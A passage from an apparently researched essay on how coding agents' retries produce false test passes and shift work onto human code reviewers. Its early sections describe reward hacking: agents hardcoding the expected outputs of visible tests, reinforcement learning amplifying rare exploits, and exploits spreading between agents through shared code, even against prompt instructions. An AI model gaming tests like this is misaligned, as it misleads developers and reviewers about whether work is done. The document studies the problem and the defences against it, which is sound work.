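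Additional rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in some settings the worst cases became more severe. Selection can favour an exploit. In one run, the task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run. An early candidate was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the harness kept it because its visible score was higher.

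But deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most of the gap came from features that worked alone but not together, which is an ordinary programming mistake. The gap therefore measures false passes of every kind, although Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking", the usual term for scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. Showing agents tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

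### How training makes rare exploits common

So far q has been fixed for each model, but training can change it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at each problem, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If q is 0.001, a developer who reads a few hundred attempts will probably see no exploit. But with 64 attempts per problem, about 6.2% of problems (1 − 0.999⁶⁴) yield at least one exploit, compared with 1.6% with 16 attempts.

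A common training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for the same problem. The strength of the adjustment is

(r − μ)/σ.

Suppose that a failure earns 0 and a pass earns 1. If 32 of the 64 attempts pass, each pass gets a value of 1. If only one passes, it gets a value of 7.9. When that one pass is an exploit on a problem the model can't yet solve, training reinforces the exploit strongly and has no correct solution to reinforce instead. The next round starts with a higher q, so more problems yield exploits.

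In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded this process in 325 training runs. They trained two small Qwen3 models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole, using 16 to 64 attempts per problem, and noted when exploits reached half of all attempts. This could happen sooner with more attempts per problem. This is the clearest experimental link between the number of attempts and deliberate exploitation, although it concerns attempts during training, not retries by a finished agent.

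The initial exploit rate alone did not predict when exploits would take over. Some models that rarely exploited the loophole at first came to rely on it sooner than models that had done so more often. The order of the problems also affected when this happened. Starting with easy problems tended to speed up the takeover, perhaps because the hard problems then came all together, with few correct solutions to compete with the exploits. Deng and colleagues delayed the takeover by 97% on average by using a simulator to choose better orders.

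In one version of the experiment, the models could see a few of the tests. At first, most attempts that passed only those tests were honest mistakes, and far fewer clearly hardcoded the expected answers. Hardcoding later came to dominate, probably because it works on many problems, while a particular mistake helps on one.

The effect also occurs with loopholes that nobody planted. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9%. Developers also describe constantly repairing their training tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during one training run, even though they had audited the tasks beforehand. Some of the fixes were for broken tasks, not exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated agent that searched the training tasks for loopholes.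 The agent found many that had not come up in training, and the developers repeated the search until it found no more.

### Exploits that pass between agents

An agent can also pick up an exploit from the work it reads. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on hard contest problems, using a test system with known weaknesses. The models had first read documents about how such systems work. All four learned to exploit the test system. In a separate experiment, they did so even when the prompt forbade it, though later and less often.

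The researchers then showed passing programs from two of these models to other agents that had not had this training. The programs were written for other problems, so the agents could copy an approach but not an answer. In another experiment, agents whose first submission failed received the error output and could try again. The table shows results for agents that had seen ten programs from one of the exploiting models.

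| Agent | Exploits among single submissions | Initially failed tasks with an exploit during retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never copied the exploit in a single submission but often did so after failing. The columns aren't directly comparable, because the right-hand one covers only tasks where the first submission failed and allows several tries at each. Opus 4.7 probably scores lower in that column because it had already passed most tasks, largely with exploits. The retry figures also varied widely between repetitions. Still, they are the best evidence here that agents can turn to an exploit after failing, at least when they already have an example of one.

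Without an example, failure did almost nothing. In another set-up, one agent wrote a plan and a second agent wrote the code, revising it after each failed test. When the planner had not learned to exploit the tests, the coding agents used one of the known exploits on at most 1.0% of problems, even after repeated failures. When the planner had learned to, retries under a fixed plan raised the exploit rate for all 13 coding agents in one comparison. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, it rose from 4.7% to 15.1%. (The researchers counted only three kinds of exploit, so agents may have found others by themselves.)

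Exploits in earlier attempts affect what a retry should carry over, because it can inherit them through a transcript or shared memory file, but not if it starts fresh. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested a shared record of past submissions and results, and several agents picked up exploits from it.

They also worked out when an exploit spreads through a chain of agents, each of which reads k passing programs from the one before. Let θ be the chance that an agent adopts the exploit when one of the k programs contains it, and let u be the agent's chance of passing when none does. While exploits are still rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing programs by

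R = kθ/u.

The share grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For example, with k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.6 on easy tasks (u = 0.8) and 1.7 on hard tasks (u = 0.3). Easy tasks produce enough honest solutions to dilute the exploits, but hard tasks produce too few. In the experiments, exploits multiplied along one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents on hard tasks, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive at each step.

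Code review reduced the number of exploits delivered. When coding agents had to check whether their own submission solved the task, all of them delivered fewer exploits, though most still delivered some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most exploits, but most of these reviewers let more through when they could see that the tests had passed. The strictest reviewers accepted almost no exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions.

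## The review work that reaches people

Most firms have a person review an agent's work before it goes into their product. The agent, or the developer who runs it, submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a short description. A colleague reads the change, asks for corrections, and then approves or rejects it. Automatic tests have usually run by then, so the colleague mostly reads work that has already passed them.

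Retries can add to review work because more tasks produce a result that passes and a larger share of those results is wrong. A false pass takes at least as long to review as a correct result, since the reviewer doesn't know in advance which it is.

### Half an hour per review

In the 100-task example, 60 tasks are easy and 40 are hard, and the agent stops work on a task once a result passes. Suppose a developer needs 30 minutes to review each result. With one attempt per task, about 32 results pass, and reviewing them takes 16 hours, or 31 minutes per correct result. With up to 50 attempts per task, about 91 pass, and reviewing them takes 46 hours, or 40 minutes per correct result.

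Later correct results take more review time than these averages show. Going from one attempt to fifty adds about 39 correct results and 30 hours of review, or 46 minutes per additional correct result. The last column of the table gives this figure for each row compared with the row above it.

| Attempts allowed | Results to review | Review time | Per correct result | Per additional correct result |
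|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 16 h | 31 min | – |
| 5 | 64 | 32 h | 32 min | 34 min |
| 10 | 70 | 35 h | 34 min | 60 min |
| 50 | 91 | 46 h | 40 min | 90 min |

Two in three of the latest passes are false, so a developer has to read three on average to find a good one. At half an hour each, that would take 90 minutes, but it would probably take longer in practice because changes to difficult code tend to need more time.

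Review also costs far more than the attempts. At 55 cents per attempt and $80 per hour of a developer's time, one attempt at each of the 100 tasks costs $55 in total, and reviewing the results costs about $1,270. With a limit of fifty attempts per task, the agent makes about 1,160 attempts for $640, and the reviews cost about $3,650.

Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on what happens when the agent fails. Suppose a developer then does the task by hand, which takes time T, while a review takes time r. A correct result saves T − r, and a false pass wastes r if the reviewer catches it. Another attempt saves human time on average when

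p(T − r) > qr.

This is true if a developer would need more than about 31 minutes to do an easy task by hand, or more than 90 minutes to do a hard one. If every task would take two hours by hand, the agent should keep trying, even though most of its late passes are false. If every task would take one hour, a false pass wastes as much time as a correct result saves, so h is 1 and the best limit is seven attempts, as before.

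All of this assumes that reviewers catch every false pass. If they missed three in ten false passes, they would let through 0.4 wrong results with one attempt per task and 6.6 with up to fifty attempts.

### Several candidates for one task

Some users ask for several solutions and compare them. Suppose the agent makes five attempts at every task, even after one passes, and the reviewer reads all 159 candidates that pass. The review takes 80 hours, and about 60 tasks have at least one correct candidate. If the agent stops at its first pass instead, the review takes 32 hours and 59 tasks have a correct candidate.

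The later candidates for a task should be quicker to read, because the reviewer already understands the problem. If they take 10 minutes each, the total falls to 48 hours, which is still 50% more than reviewing only the first pass.

A reviewer who reads the candidates one at a time and stops at the first correct one needs only about 33 hours to find all 60. The expense comes from comparing candidates, so a harness can save most of it by holding the others back until the reviewer rejects one. (A comparison can still be worthwhile when the correct solutions differ a lot in quality, which this calculation ignores.)

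With fifty attempts per task, 1,590 candidates would pass. No team would read them all, so an automatic judge would have to choose among them, which would introduce the selection errors that come with best-of-N.

### What happened at firms that adopted agents

Firms keep records of pull requests and reviews, but usually not of how many attempts an agent made at each change. Field studies therefore measure the overall effect of AI-written code on review. Retries probably contribute to that effect, because agents retry routinely, but nobody has measured how much.

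The largest study is by Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. The two Harvard economists used data from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so they compared how work changed at a firm after adoption with how it changed over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, gives the effect of adoption only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar trends. Chen and Stratton argue that the firms would have, because the timing of adoption depended partly on how long security and legal approval took.

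The paper's results differ between versions. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, with data up to March. The 14 November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August. Woodruff (2026) reports its main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
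| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | More | +38.6% |

A task counts as finished when the firm marks it as resolved in its tracker, which happens once the code is in use. The November version's estimate of the rise in finished work is above 12%, the upper limit in the August version. Agents may have been better in the added months, or the estimate may be sensitive to the sample. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

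The August version also reports that reviewers asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. Combining the November figures gives a rough estimate of the extra checking. Pull requests per finished task rose by about 19% (1.357/1.137). Each pull request also received more comments, so comments per finished task rose by about 65%.

The average wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the period of active review by 58.5%. Longer approval times don't necessarily mean more work, because a change can wait for days while nobody reads it. Chen and Stratton's estimates of labour are more relevant here, with coding labour falling by 22.7% and review labour rising by 43.4%. This is good evidence that AI-written code moves human effort from writing to checking, although the firms in the sample all pay for software to track their engineers and may manage review better than most.

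Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff takes the gap between submitted and finished work as a sign that reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back. That would explain why bug reports didn't increase, but some of the extra pull requests may have been sound work that nobody had listed as a task.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap on GitHub, the website where many projects share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Eastwood's summary of their study of more than 100,000 developers, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that coding activity rose by up to 180% but software releases rose by only 30%. This gap doesn't measure review burden, because review is just one of the human steps between writing code and releasing it.

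Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the lines of code per human-submitted change at Meta rose by 105.9% over a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same work, developers now produce about three times as many lines for others to read. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

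Meta compared one year with the next, so its figures can't separate the effect of agents from other changes at the company as well as Chen and Stratton's design can. But Meta does document a link to retries. Its coding agent, RACER, tries again when a build or test fails or a reviewer leaves a comment. It was adding about 3,000 changes a week to the codebase, 59% of them without human revisions.

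### When the reviewer becomes the grader

A retry after a review comment takes human time, unlike a retry after a failed test. The reviewer, whose time costs $80 an hour, in effect acts as the grader by reading the new version, deciding whether it is acceptable and explaining what is still wrong.

Several reviewers describe this in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They don't name the company, but three of the four work at Microsoft. One interviewee had tried to coach a code author's agent through review comments, but it still couldn't do the task properly. Another felt like "a pass through back to these LLMs".

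Interviewees also complained that authors submit code they haven't read. One asked an author about a choice in the code and was told "AI just did this and I left it like that". The survey partly supports this complaint. Of the respondents, 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. But there was no clear increase in problems that the author should have caught, and respondents said that authors now ignored their comments less often.

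The interviewees may have a worse experience than the typical reviewer because Newman and colleagues chose most of them for their heavy review loads. The survey went to a random sample of people who had recently commented on a change, but only 9% responded, and annoyed reviewers may have been more likely to answer.

The table shows some of the other comparisons with the time before AI-assisted coding.

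| | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Changes without evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |

The rise in subtly incorrect code matters most when that code passes the tests. Interviewees described changes that passed and fixed a local problem but caused harm elsewhere. One was an AI-written fix for a mail program that would have changed how everyone viewed their mail almost all the time, and the team noticed only after accepting it. Catching such a mistake takes someone who knows the wider program, and a firm can't quickly hire more people who do. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's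 data.

### What reviewers catch

A review is worth the reviewer's time only if the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Maintainers decide which changes a software project accepts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how they judge code that has passed automatic tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They would have refused to merge about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

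The maintainers also reviewed the known-good human fixes, without being told which patches were human, and approved only 68% of them. Some refusals therefore reflect strict standards or differences of opinion, not faults specific to AI. LeadDev reports that maintainers refused between half and two thirds of passing AI solutions, depending on the model. That is roughly 18 to 35 percentage points above the 32% refusal rate for human fixes.

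Maintainers may also refuse a solution that works but is hard to read or doesn't fit the project, so a refusal doesn't prove that the pass was false. METR says it is not claiming that agents can't pass a maintainer's review, and the models in the study are no longer the newest. Still, every refusal takes up a reviewer's time, whatever the reason for it. At 30 minutes per review, each accepted result takes an hour of review if maintainers refuse half, and 90 minutes if they refuse two thirds. At the refusal rate for the human fixes, it would take 44 minutes.

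*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-written changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human-written ones over twelve months. After passing review and automatic checks, however, they were less likely to need a rollback. This fits a process in which machines handle the failures, since a failed build uses computing time but doesn't need a reviewer.

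The comparison provides limited evidence about review, because developers may give AI the safer tasks and teams mostly roll back changes that cause obvious trouble. Computing resource use also grew slightly faster for AI-written code (to 1.31 times its starting level) than for human-written code (to 1.25 times). Wasteful code can pass a test and never prompt a rollback.

### Do tired reviewers approve more?

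If people have too much to review, they may start approving changes without reading them properly, a habit often called approval fatigue. This fatigue would make retries more harmful, because late false passes would reach reviewers when they were least likely to catch them.

Reviewers do report the fatigue. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said that reviewing drained them more than before, compared with 24% who disagreed, and 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said of rushed authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". But these are reports of how reviewers feel, and they don't show whether reviews became less careful.

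Records of actual reviews are less clear. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents began contributing. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as the fatigue account predicts. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. Without the comparison group, agents would have received the blame. (Developers in those projects may also have used AI in ways that left no trace, in which case AI could still be part of the wider trend.)

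Chen and Stratton found the opposite change at firms, where reviews became slower and attracted more comments. Woodruff had argued in an earlier essay that most teams respond to a large volume of code by approving it with little scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading Chen and Stratton's November results. The difference may arise because employers can assign people to review, which GitHub projects often can't do. The estimated rise in review labour suggests that employers did assign people, but neither study tested this explanation.

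*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), summarised by Newman and colleagues, follows a mid-sized company whose management told developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Some changes also receive no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period from early 2024 to mid-2026, about 80% of changes without signs of AI use received a review. The rate for changes with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

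That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a minority of prolific contributors must account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for people who submit exceptionally large numbers of changes, whether or not there is evidence that they use AI. Volume seems to matter more than whether AI wrote the code. Retries could make this worse by letting one person submit more passing changes, although some of the unreviewed changes may be routine updates that need little checking.

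None of these studies compares how many faults the same reviewer misses with a short queue and with a long one. A firm could measure this by adding known false passes to its review queue and recording how many each reviewer catches as the queue grows.

### Projects that don't pay their reviewers

A firm pays for both the attempts and the reviews, so it has a reason to balance them. In an open-source project, where anyone can propose a change, a stranger may pay for the attempts while an unpaid maintainer does the review. If an attempt costs 55 cents and its review takes half an hour, the maintainer gives up time worth $40 at a firm's rate of $80 an hour, about 70 times the cost of the attempt.

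An outside contributor therefore has little reason to stop retrying at the point where a firm would. On the hard tasks in the example, a maintainer would spend 90 minutes reviewing submissions for each correct result, even if the project would rather have fixed the problem itself in an hour. A contributor who cares only about getting a change accepted would still find another attempt worthwhile.

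Scientific American reports that some open-source projects have received more low-quality, AI-driven submissions, which take up their core developers' time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that AI-generated code goes through more rounds of review than human-written code. It also describes the policies that projects have adopted in response, which generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and take responsibility for the result.

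Such policies would address reviewers' needs more directly than a ban would. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review, and found that they did not reject changes just because AI had written them. The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on a reviewer when a change arrives without a reason, evidence that it works or a person who answers for it. A contributor who had to supply these with every submission would do part of the work that each extra one creates.

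A disclosure rule doesn't limit retries. A contributor can truthfully disclose that they used AI without mentioning that the agent failed forty times first.

### Filtering before a person reads

The first argument against the claim about review burden is that tests reject most failed attempts before a person sees them. In the example, with up to fifty attempts allowed per task, the agent makes about 1,160 attempts and the tests reject about 1,070 of them. Nobody would use an agent this way if a developer had to check every attempt by hand. Even tests that are far from perfect can save developers a lot of reading.

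A second automatic check can save more review work. Suppose an AI reviewer examines each result that passes the tests, and the agent tries again after a rejection. Assume the reviewer rejects 60% of false passes, close to the rate at which the better model monitor caught exploits on larger tasks, and 5% of correct results. The table shows the effect with up to fifty attempts per task.

| | Tests only | Tests and AI reviewer |
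|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| False passes | 22.0 | 11.2 |
| Human review time | 46 h | 42 h |
| Review time per correct result | 40 min | 35 min |

The AI reviewer halves the number of false passes. It also rejects some correct results, but the developer still receives more correct results overall, because a false pass on a hard task would otherwise end the agent's attempts. When the reviewer rejects a false pass, the agent often gets another chance to find a real solution. The developer also has fewer results to read.

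The calculation treats rejections as independent. This is optimistic, because an AI reviewer built on a model similar to the agent's may miss the same mistake every time.

AI review is already common but has not removed the problem. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. In Newman and colleagues' survey, the 82% of respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than the others did (a correlation of 0.16).

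People with the longest queues may be the most likely to turn to AI review, so this doesn't show that it is useless. One interviewee had built a review agent because their queue was so long. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. But more than half said AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and a similar share found the comments too long or complex just as often. A developer who has to check every AI comment can lose much of the time saved.

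*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) attributes some of this noise to AI reviewers that comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security. It describes Spotlight, a tool that marks the risky parts of a change, ranks them by severity and suggests what to check. If Spotlight works well, a person can skim the rest of the change.

Meta's RADAR system goes further and merges some code changes without waiting for a person. One model estimates the chance that a change will cause an incident. Another reads the code and approves it only if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Just reading the merged changes, at five minutes each, would have taken people about 27,600 hours.

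Developers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR chooses low-risk changes, which should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. To compare automatic review with human review, Meta would have to randomly assign similar low-risk changes to one or the other. The results do support the narrower claim that a firm can take many routine changes out of the human queue without an obvious increase in incidents.

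RADAR also limits how much an agent can get through by retrying. Each set of instructions for Meta's coding agent has a daily cap on changes, which can reach 2,000 for sets with a good safety record. To qualify at all, a set must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and have a low rate of human rejections. An agent that produced many plausible but wrong changes would soon lose its right to skip human review, if someone noticed the mistakes.

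Firms can also ask authors to check their own submissions before anyone else reads them. In Newman and colleagues' survey, respondents who had used or seen changes to organisation and workflow picked this one as helpful more often than any other. Self-checking saves human time overall only if the author finds faults faster than the reviewer would, which is plausible for an author who knows the task but less so for one who has never read the code.

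Reviewers would benefit from knowing how many attempts the agent needed. They used to adjust their scrutiny to the author's record, but one interviewee said that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's work. In the 100-task example, 4% of the results that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 18% of those that pass on attempts 2 to 10 and 67% of those that pass later. A reviewer who saw the attempt count could read the early passes quickly and spend the time saved on the late ones.

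When the harness runs the retries itself, it already has the number of attempts, so attaching that number to the pull request would take little effort. Researchers could also use it to separate the effect of retries from that of AI-written code in general, by comparing review time and rejections for changes that passed on the first attempt with those for changes that passed on the tenth. They would have to compare tasks of similar difficulty, since code for hard tasks takes longer to review even when a person writes it.
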